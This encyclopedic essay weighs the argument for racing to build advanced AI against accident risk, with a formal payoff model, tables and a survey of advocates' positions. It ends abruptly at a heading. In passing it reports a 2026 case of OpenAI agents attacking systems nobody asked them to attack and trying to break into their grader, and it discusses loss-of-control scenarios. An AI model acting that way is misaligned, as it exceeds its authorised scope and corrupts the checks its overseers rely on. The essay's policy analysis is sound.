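# Accident risk in arguments for building advanced AI first

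## The argument for racing and the two losses it compares

According to the racing argument, a country or company should build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as it must to have it before its rivals. Governments, AI companies and writers on security have made this argument since the early 2020s, mostly with the United States and China in mind. Its force comes from the loss that a side risks by holding back, since it may end up living under the power of a rival that did not. Critics point to a different loss. Rushed AI may do serious harm that its makers did not intend, and that harm could fall on winner and loser alike.

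Companies are racing each other to build advanced AI, and so are states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies competing to build the most capable systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the two firms "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Superintelligence means AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks believe that the first state to reach something like artificial general intelligence (AGI) will use it for strategic gain and win. AGI means AI at least as capable as the most competent people across all kinds of mental work.

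The two races reinforce each other, because a company can cite the foreign rival when it argues against rules at home. OpenAI, for example, told the US government that limits on using copyrighted material would hurt the country's chances against China.

### How the argument took shape

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects the main statements of the case for racing before arguing against it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in 2023 that the greatest single risk of AI was Chinese dominance of it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long forecast that was reportedly read in Washington. He predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission,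 which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title.

A government can try to keep a general technological advantage over China without rushing towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observed at the end of 2024 that the dominant view in US politics was still that the country should keep such an advantage. Political slogans blur the difference between the two goals. When a reporter asked President Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press reporters Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, also quote House Speaker Mike Johnson, who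 wanted "some guardrails" but would not give up the edge over China.

Trump was responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had called on the industry to slow down the day before. Amodei is hard to place on either side. In 2024 he urged a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". In a January 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) excerpted, he described China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". Anthropic takes the same line in its policy writing, stating that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei still worries about authoritarian power but asks for a slower pace anyway.

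*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think the American camps for and against slowing AI down both want to contain China and differ only over method. Whether China is racing to superintelligence is less clear than American speeches suggest. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratory leaders now talk openly about AI systems that improve themselves, and that the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The post gives the impression that these firms take human-level AI seriously but superintelligence rather less so. It also notes that the Communist Party's theory journal warned in November 2026 that AI could come to threaten human survival, and that Trump said a few days later, after meeting President Xi Jinping, that the two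 countries would set up "joint guardrails".

### What a racer has to believe

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing more narrowly than ordinary ambition. An actor races when its decisions about AI are driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI before others. Racing leads the actor to avoid rules or voluntary limits that would slow its own work, and to try to slow its rival's.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that the argument for racing rests on four assumptions. The first is that AGI is feasible soon, since otherwise there is no hurry. The second is that controlling AGI while others do not would give an actor what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Automated labour would supposedly lead to very fast economic and technical growth, and that growth to military superiority. The third is that national security and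 prosperity depend heavily on who holds that advantage. The fourth is that some other actor is already racing or is likely to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun.

None of the four is about the chance that the AI goes wrong. Many supporters of racing accept that this danger exists, but the argument can be, and often is, stated without mentioning it.

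How bad it is to lose the race also depends on whose interests count. In the version of the argument that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine, the United States should race because doing so is in its national interest. A moral version would have to show that an American victory is much better for the world as a whole. A person could accept the first version and reject the second, and would then give very different estimates of how bad losing is for the United States and for the world.

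### Accident, misuse and alignment

Critics of racing have accidents in mind, in which an AI system causes serious harm by doing something its developers did not intend. Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) give two examples of misuse: fake video used to disrupt politics and drones that carry explosives to a target. Their standard example of an accident is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

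An accident can still be someone's fault. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first suspected its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to argue that focusing on the immediate cause, whether a faulty machine or a malicious user, misses the incentives behind it. This matters for the racing argument because competition is one of those incentives.

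The distinction between misuse and accidents also matters because the two fears can support opposite conclusions about racing. A country that expects its rival to do evil with AI has a motive to build it first, but fear of accidents is a reason not to race wherever moving faster means taking less care.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. A misaligned system may be highly competent and still do harm, because it uses its abilities to pursue something else. Amodei describes a case from 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that no one had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults.

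Loss of control is the most extreme kind of accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, classifies it as a malfunction rather than malicious use, and describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The two categories can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could deliberately cause a loss of control by choosing to release highly autonomous systems. It adds that loss of control could also happen gradually as AI systems gain economic and political influence.

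Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, explains the urgency on both sides. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a small lead could become a large one within months, which is a reason to want the lead. The process could also move too fast for developers to understand what they are building. Amodei writes that it has been starting across the industry since about the summer of 2026.

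### Competition and caution

Holden Karnofsky named the two ways of seeing the problem in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), five years before the American quarrel of September 2026. He was helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time and now works at Anthropic. In the "competition" frame, what matters most is who develops transformative AI, and so which governments and companies will make the key decisions when it arrives. The "caution" frame is mainly about how they develop it, with the worst outcomes coming from haste and recklessness.

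The two frames lead to opposite policies. Someone who sees a competition wants to speed up AI laboratories in the better country and often favours an adversarial foreign policy, while someone who sees a need for caution wants trust between the great powers and less investment in speeding up AI. Karnofsky allowed for exceptions, such as a cautious person who wants to move fast now so that one country gains a large enough lead to slow down later.

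Karnofsky put serious weight on both frames, but he expected people to overrate competition for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Helping the good side beat the bad side is more stirring than helping everyone avoid a result nobody wants. People are too sure which side is the good one. Speeding up a favoured laboratory is lucrative and exciting work, and misaligned AI sounded like science fiction. These psychological points are a reason to check one's enthusiasm for racing, but they don't show that racing is wrong, and Karnofsky did not claim that they did. He thought the choice between the frames depended largely on how hard alignment will be, which is an open question. People who expect it to be easy tend to favour competition, because they assume that whoever builds the AI first will be able to use it.

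### One scale for both losses

Comparing the two frames requires putting both losses on the same scale. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early mathematical model of an AI race, provides a convenient scale. A developer assigns a value of 1 to its own safe success, 0 to a disaster, and 1 − e to a rival's safe success, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the developer does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

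Two probabilities complete the picture. Let a be the chance of an accident, and assume for now that it is the same whoever wins. Let w be the chance that one's own side wins. With probability a the result is an accident, worth 0. Otherwise one's own side wins with probability w, which is worth 1, or the rival wins with probability 1 − w, which is worth 1 − e. The average over the accident-free cases is w + (1 − w)(1 − e), which simplifies to 1 − e(1 − w). The expected value is therefore:

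**(1 − a)(1 − e(1 − w))**

The first factor is the chance of avoiding an accident. The second is the value of the outcome if there is no accident, given that the rival may be in charge. Because the two factors are multiplied, an accident eliminates any gain from racing.

Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9, and that the accident risk is 5% without racing and a with it. At e = 0.5, restraint is worth 0.95 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.76, and racing is worth (1 − a) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.95 × (1 − a). The two are equal when a is 20%, so racing is the better choice only if its accident risk is below 20%.

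| Enmity (e) | Value of not racing | Value of racing if no accident happened | Racing pays only while its accident risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | about 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.90 | about 37% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.80 | about 76% |

In the row for e = 1, only one's own safe victory has any value, and its probability without racing is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. A racer with a 90% chance of winning can accept an accident risk of up to about 37% before the chance of a safe victory falls below 57%. At e = 0, the racer gains nothing by winning, so any added danger makes racing the worse choice.

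In the last row, e is above 1, which means that the rival's safe victory is worse than the accident. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster, but they leave this possibility out of their model. With the numbers above, once e reaches 2.5, racing is the better choice at any accident risk short of certainty. If the accident is human extinction, an e above 1 requires the belief that everyone's death would be better than life under the rival. Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI as the worst outcome in general but allowed exceptions, such as a future in which power goes to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

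The value of e therefore depends heavily on which accident is set at zero. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Many people would prefer even that to permanent rule by a hostile dictatorship, so their e would exceed 1 on a scale with that accident at zero. If extinction is at zero instead, the same people's e may fall well below 1. The probability a must be for the same accident used to set e. Taking e from the milder accident and a from the far less likely extreme one makes racing look much better than it is.

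### What w and e leave open

In the example, racing raises the chance of winning, w, by a generous 30 percentage points. The most extra accident risk that racing can justify is (1 − a) × e × (gain in w), divided by the value of racing if no accident happened. Because enmity, e, is multiplied by the gain in w, even a frightening rival justifies little extra risk if racing barely changes who wins.

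That gain may be small. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. This figure is rough, and it is not a probability of winning. But if skipping those measures raised w only from 0.88 to 0.90, then at e = 0.5 racing would be the better choice only if its accident risk stayed below 6%, compared with 5% under restraint. At e = 1 the limit would be about 7%.

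"Whoever wins AI wins" is a claim about e, and the call to stay ahead of China is a claim about w. Suppose a Chinese victory would be as bad as the accident, and racing would raise the chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. Racing is then the better choice if it brings a 30% risk of an accident and the worse choice if it brings 40%. Neither claim helps to establish how large that risk is, so the argument is incomplete without a claim about a. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe one that a supporter could make. Alignment research may need highly capable models to study and to work with, in which case slower development would also slow the safety work, and racing would add less to a than critics suppose.

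An accident risk figure on its own is incomplete in the same way. According to Smith, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Suppose the risk were exactly 10% with racing and 5% with restraint. In the first example, racing would still be better than restraint at e = 0.5 but worse at e = 0.1.

The formula also assumes that the rival doesn't react. In the first example, w rises to 0.9 because one side speeds up while the other doesn't. If the rival speeds up too, w may fall back to 0.6 while the extra accident risk remains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that supporters of racing usually model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side does better by racing whatever the other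 does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3. Katzke and Futerman argue instead that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to.

The accident risk can determine which of these two pictures applies. In one example, e stays at 0.5, a side's chance of winning falls to 0.3 if only its rival races, and the accident risk rises by the same amount whether one side races or both do.

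| Who races | Value if racing brings a 15% accident risk | Value if racing brings a 30% accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side (5% risk) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| One's own side only | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Both sides | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| The rival only | 0.55 | 0.46 |

At an accident risk of 15%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. At 30%, racing is better only if the rival is already racing, and a side that could trust the other to hold back would hold back too. These descriptions fit exactly only if the rival has similar payoffs. Two governments that fear each other equally may therefore face different games because they hold different beliefs about accidents.

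The value of a may also depend on who wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a developer who believes it is more careful than its rivals can argue that winning would reduce the risk. A single value for a also leaves out later risks, since a winner who survives the first superintelligence still has to build or restrain the next one.

"Winning" may be the least certain term. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very rapid leap in capability and could undermine nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, the loser could catch up, and e would shrink. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would mean to lead in AI: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long? He also asks why anyone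 should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant.

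## How bad a rival's victory would be, and the appeal to democratic values

Supporters of racing usually appeal to democracy to defend a high value of e, which measures how much worse a rival's safe victory would be than one's own. They argue that advanced AI will give its owner decisive military and economic power, and that an authoritarian state would use that power for surveillance, repression and lasting domination, so democracies must have it first. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both published versions of this argument in 2024, but neither quantified how much worse the authoritarian outcome would be.

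### Altman's two futures and Amodei's entente

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the simpler version of the argument in *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in the Washington Post in July 2024. He describes two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and open up access to it. In the other, authoritarian states and movements use it to cement and expand their power. "There is no third option", he writes. He predicts that an authoritarian regime that led in AI would keep the medical and scientific benefits to itself, force foreign companies to hand over user data, spy on its own citizens in new ways and build cyberweapons for use abroad.

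Altman's remedy is a coalition led by the United States, with better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and new international bodies to set norms. He told Axios (2024) that he did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in government. The op-ed mentions safety norms and a continuing dialogue with China, but it does not estimate the chance that the AI itself goes wrong. On the day it appeared, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require safe AI welcomed his points on cybersecurity and export controls but complained that the rest fell short (Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024)).

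Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the diseases and poverty that AI could end. He is less confident about AI's effects on democracy and peace. He sees no strong reason to think that it will inherently favour either, and he expects it to improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. He therefore wants democracies to have the advantage when powerful AI arrives.

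Amodei calls his proposal an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use military superiority as the stick and, as the carrot, offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that support it. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. The best result would be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the dominance they had at the end of the Cold War. He describes the plan as his current guess, warns that it would be very difficult, and says that a forthcoming paper from the research organisation RAND sets out roughly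 the same strategy.

Unlike Altman, Amodei explains why a rival might accept defeat. The offer of shared benefits makes losing less harmful to China, which weakens its motive to race. The coalition's military superiority has the opposite effect, because Chinese leaders would have to trust a coalition that had just acquired the means to overwhelm them.

### What the argument needs

The claim about decisive power is true only if a lead in AI gives the leader strength that a rival cannot offset before catching up.

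The claim about authoritarian use has to show that the harm depends on China being first, as well as that the Chinese Communist Party represses people today. A government can watch its own citizens with AI that is six months behind the best, so an American victory does nothing for those citizens unless the United States then withholds the technology or brings about political change. A commenter in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, an online discussion of existential risk, argues that people rarely get to choose between AGI in the United States and AGI in China, and that a more realistic choice is whether China gets it 6–12 months after the United States or 3–6 months after. Much of the domestic repression that Altman fears would happen either way, and it adds to e only to the extent that an American lead would prevent it. Amodei's entente is at least meant to give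 the lead such an effect, by restricting chips and offering a bargain.

Even then, the argument that democracies must be first depends on two more conditions. The winner's AI has to obey the winner, and the winner has to use its power much better than China would, which probably means remaining a democracy.

### From better models to domination

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, a debate specialist, replied a day later that this is an "incomplete link chain", meaning that it leaves out steps between the cause and the harm. One country can lead in cyberattack while another leads in robotics or in putting AI to work in factories. Someone also has to mine the minerals for the drones, make the parts, train the units and move the equipment to the battlefield. Bauschard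 would still call it a serious advantage if China could attack American weapons and infrastructure through computer networks and the United States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would be decisive even if AI becomes extremely powerful. They picture progress as numbered capability levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. To get far enough ahead, the leader would have to stop rivals from copying or stealing its models. On a five-level scale of computer security, they put AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025, and only the top level protects against the most determined state attackers. A rival that saw defeat coming could also sabotage or bomb data centres.

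Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to domination. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. Rendall and his co-authors are less confident that anyone can know this. They compare humans who speculate about what a superintelligence could do to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them.

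A supporter of racing can reply that recursive self-improvement might turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone can steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as an open question. The supporter can also drop the claim that the winner would dominate the world, and argue instead that a large military advantage would let China coerce its neighbours. But this weaker claim lowers e, since the loser could still catch up.

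Insisting that the advantage would be decisive gives the side that is behind a reason to attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed US companies were close to AGI. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's computer research while the danger still sounds like science fiction, but they think war would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The belief that justifies a high e therefore also raises the chance of war, which the simple comparison between accident and defeat leaves out.

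### An AI that serves nobody's values

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, called the entente a delusion in *The Hopium Wars*. He describes the race to AGI as a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He expects both sides to lose massively once either finishes, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. An AI that nobody controls will not promote democracy, whoever built it. He adds that a Western entente virtually guarantees that China will race too, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety.

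Tegmark claims that the accident risk, a, is so high that the difference between the two governments hardly matters. His argument does not depend on e being low, so a reader can accept it and still believe that Chinese rule would be dreadful. Tegmark would have countries go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Developers of AGI would have to wait until they could give numerical safety guarantees like those regulators demand for jet engines.

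A commenter replied that the real disagreement is over whether loss of control is more likely and more dangerous than permanent authoritarianism. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 5–25% and the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50–75%. Tegmark answered that it would be crazy to launch AGI without the numerical limits on risk that society sets for aeroplanes.

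The figures are one person's guess about another's beliefs, but they explain how somebody could fear accidents and still want to race. To judge whether racing is right, one would also need to know how much it changes each probability. If, for example, racing cut the chance of permanent authoritarianism from 60% to 50% but raised the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20%, it would be worthwhile only for someone who thought authoritarianism about as bad as the catastrophe, or worse.

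Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that the same systems will obey the state in China. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run alignment risks and would threaten democracies "even if they avoid those risks". But Amodei does assume that American companies are better at preventing such accidents, and an appeal to democratic values cannot establish that.

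### Power inside a democracy

Amodei accepts that a victory for democracies abroad would not settle the contest between democracy and autocracy within each country. He hopes that AI controlled by democracies would promote freedom by making people healthier, richer and better informed.

His critics on the left expect that a rush to build AI will concentrate power instead. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their systems. The magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic, and warns about what the American military would do with such power under its present commander-in-chief. An essay from June 2026, *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, predicts that AI will help lock in an American oligarchy.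 It argues that the United States has been the world's largest economy for decades and has not shared that wealth equitably, so there is little reason to expect it to share the wealth from superintelligence.

Every government today depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order, but a president with enough obedient AI would depend on them much less.

The online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* began with the complaint that advocates of racing take American superiority for granted. Some commenters replied that the courts, the free press and regular elections would give Americans a few chances to change course as AI transformed their economy. They also expected the world to hear sooner about accidents in the United States, and contrasted this with the Chinese government's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Others cited the mass detention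 of Uyghurs and the crackdown in Hong Kong.

These are good reasons to prefer an American winner, but racing can weaken the checks those reasons depend on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race rewards secrecy, because open research helps competitors, and that legislation and public debate take time. If a few officials and one company ran a crash programme in secret, voters and courts would have little influence over it.

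### What China wants

Lasting domination also requires a Chinese government that wants it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the race between the United States and China for global dominance as largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West. According to the passage, the actual race to AGI is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

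The June 2026 essay offers some evidence that suggests China is not sacrificing everything to build advanced AI first. China was turning away Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington lifted its ban on selling them, apparently to protect the Chinese chip industry. The Chinese government had also publicised court rulings that protect workers whom AI replaces. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. However, this may only mean that Chinese leaders expect AGI to take longer.

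Chinese commentators see the Americans as the side seeking domination. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Qi of the Global Times that the United States always assumes other countries will do to it "what they would do to others". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, dismissed talk of runaway AI as a cover story for companies whose huge investments have not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American firms "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, criticised fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development.

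A state newspaper's choice of experts is weak evidence of what China's leaders intend, but it is better evidence of how the democratic argument sounds in China. Amodei wrote of military superiority and of isolating "our worst adversaries", so a Chinese official could conclude, without misreading him, that the entente is aimed at China.

Supporters of racing can answer that a government now behind and content to sell cheap, open models might behave differently once it could impose its will on others. This fear is reasonable, but it applies to any government with such power, and China's leaders can make the same argument about the United States.

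### Attempts to estimate the gap

Most comparisons of a Chinese-led future with an American-led one are qualitative. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* is one of the more careful ones, written by a non-American to test their own preference for the United States. It argues that the average person under a permanent Communist Party government would live fairly well, because a regime that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police speech, and superintelligent planners would probably avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. The essay concedes that entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control. It also judges outcomes mostly by welfare, and says that anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake should be more pessimistic.

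The essay still concludes that an American lead is better. Its main reason is that the best futures may need moral progress that nobody can yet foresee, which a free and plural society is more likely to achieve. If humanity spreads across the universe, the difference between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be astronomical. The value of e therefore depends heavily on what one measures. It may be small if one asks how well ordinary people would live under Chinese rule, but close to 1 if one compares that future with the best that humanity could achieve and expects an American victory to come near that best.

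The June 2026 essay concludes instead that a Chinese victory "wouldn't be much worse". It calls an American oligarchy the less bad of two hells. It also suggests that a party obsessed with keeping power has a strong motive to stop an AI it can't control, although officials might hide bad news from their superiors, as they did at Chernobyl. When a reader objected that the party could use AI to automate ideological conformity, the essay's author admitted having been vague about such abuses.

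Both essays mix e with the accident risk. The first predicts less safety work in a Chinese project, and the second expresses hope for firmer state control. A commenter in the existential-risk discussion separated the two, attributing perhaps two fifths of the badness of a Chinese win to a higher risk of AI takeover and three fifths to a worse future if no takeover happens. Only the second part belongs in e, which compares safe victories. Anyone who includes both parts in e and then adds a higher accident risk for China counts that risk twice. Another participant had heard the same people switch between the two reasons depending on the audience.

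A calculation with invented inputs shows how the size of e depends on the disputes above. Suppose that each side's safe victory leads either to a free future, worth 1, or to a lasting dictatorship, and that an accident is still worth 0. In the first row of the table, a dictatorship is worth 0.5, and the chance of a free future is 0.8 if America wins and 0.2 if China wins. An American victory is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and a Chinese one 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Since e is the fraction of the American value that is lost when China wins, it is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or about 0.33.

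| Chance of lasting dictatorship if China wins | Chance of lasting dictatorship if the United States wins | Value of lasting dictatorship | Enmity (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 20% | −1 | 2.00 |

The American victory is better in every row, so a believer in democracy could accept any of them. That belief implies that e is above zero, but the case for taking extra accident risk depends on how large e is. If racing raises the chance of winning from 60% to 90%, as assumed earlier, it is worthwhile only while its accident risk is below about 8% if e is 0.11, and below about 25% if e is 0.66.

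The last row describes a dictatorship so cruel that extinction would be preferable. Altman and Amodei do not claim that a Chinese victory would be that bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, but they leave this out of the payoffs in their model. Many people who disagree about racing may therefore agree that democracy is better but differ over the third column, which they seldom discuss.

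## What racing arguments say about accidents

The best-known arguments for racing do not include a figure for the risk of an accident, which is needed to weigh an accident against a rival's victory. Some writers who make these arguments dismiss the danger or never mention it. Others describe it at length and still conclude that the United States must build advanced AI first.

Four questions help distinguish these positions: whether the author mentions accidents, whether the author gives a probability for them, whether the author says how bad they could be, and whether the danger changes what the author recommends.

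The investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* followed a year later, with one chapter on controlling AI (*Superalignment*) and another on China (*The Free World Must Prevail*). The official texts are the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Two of the commissioners also gave Axios an interview, published as *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Amodei published his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Trump and Johnson made their remarks in autumn 2026.

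These statements are influential but aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often supporters of racing mention accidents. Measuring that would take a systematic count across hearings and policy documents.

| Who and when | Mentions accidents? | Probability | How bad? | Effect on the recommendation | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, June 2023 | Yes, to dismiss them | None | Rejects the idea that AI could kill everyone | None | Denied |
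| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Yes, in a whole chapter | None | Possibly catastrophic | Win by a wide margin and spend part of the lead on safety | Reason to lead |
| The commission's AGI recommendation, November 2024 | No | None | Not discussed | None | Ignored |
| Commissioner Kuiken in Axios, February 2025 | When asked | None | "Risks along the way" | None | Admitted but outweighed |
| The White House's plan, July 2025 | Indirectly, through research on control | None in the foreword or headings | Not in the foreword or headings | Adds safety research, with dominance still the goal | Admitted but outweighed |
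| Amodei, January 2026 | Yes | Disclaims any | A danger to civilisation | Limited rules now, stronger ones if the evidence grows | Admitted but outweighed |
| Trump, September 2026 | Yes, as a "hoax" | None | Dismisses the idea that AI could destroy humanity | None beyond voluntary commitments | Denied |
| Trump, November 2026 | Only as "bad elements" | None | No detail | Accepts guardrails that don't leave the country far behind | Admitted but outweighed |
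| Johnson, September 2026 | Unclear | None | No detail | Accepts "some guardrails" that keep the edge over China | Probably admitted but outweighed |

### Denying that AI could turn on people

Andreessen opens his essay by saying that AI is not "killer software and robots" that come to life and decide to murder everyone, as in films. He argues that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone "because it's not alive" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He is more afraid of a Chinese victory, because he thinks China's government sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and intends to spread that approach around the world. His firm, a16z, advertised the essay as a counterpoint to "moral panic".

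Andreessen takes misuse more seriously than accidents. According to Fortune (2023), he agrees that AI makes cybercrime and other harmful acts easier, but he proposes building more technology in response, such as systems that let people prove who they are and which content is real. He therefore doesn't see misuse as a reason to slow down either. He wants companies, scientists and governments to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance".

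Andreessen's argument is about malice, which an accident doesn't require. Wladawsky-Berger sums up the point by comparing AI to a toaster, which is unlikely to decide to burn the house down. But toasters do sometimes start fires without deciding to, and the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 did so without malice. This gap was easier to overlook in 2023, when people mostly used AI systems to answer questions. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked outside computer systems even though they were not alive.

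Andreessen's conclusion depends heavily on his denial of accident risk. If accidents were impossible, a would be zero with or without a race. Racing would be right for anyone who even slightly preferred an American victory and thought racing made it more likely, and nobody would need to estimate how much worse a Chinese victory would be. If racing does add accident risk, the size of e matters.

Trump took a similar position in September 2026. Asked about fears over cybersecurity and safety, he said "whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). He thus answered a question about risk with a claim about the consequences of losing. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026).

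Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an opinion piece on the website UnHerd, sides with Trump. He thinks a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. China already leads in open-weight models, he writes, and users downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. Leavy objects that Amodei's plan, with its inspectors inside laboratories and tests before release, would damage America's chances of doing either.

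He may well be right that the plan would slow developers down. Inspectors can't recall a model that anyone may copy, so strict rules would be hard on open-weight developers. But a test that delays a model by a month is still worth having if it prevents a bad enough accident, so the plan isn't necessarily a mistake just because it slows them down.

### Leaving accidents out

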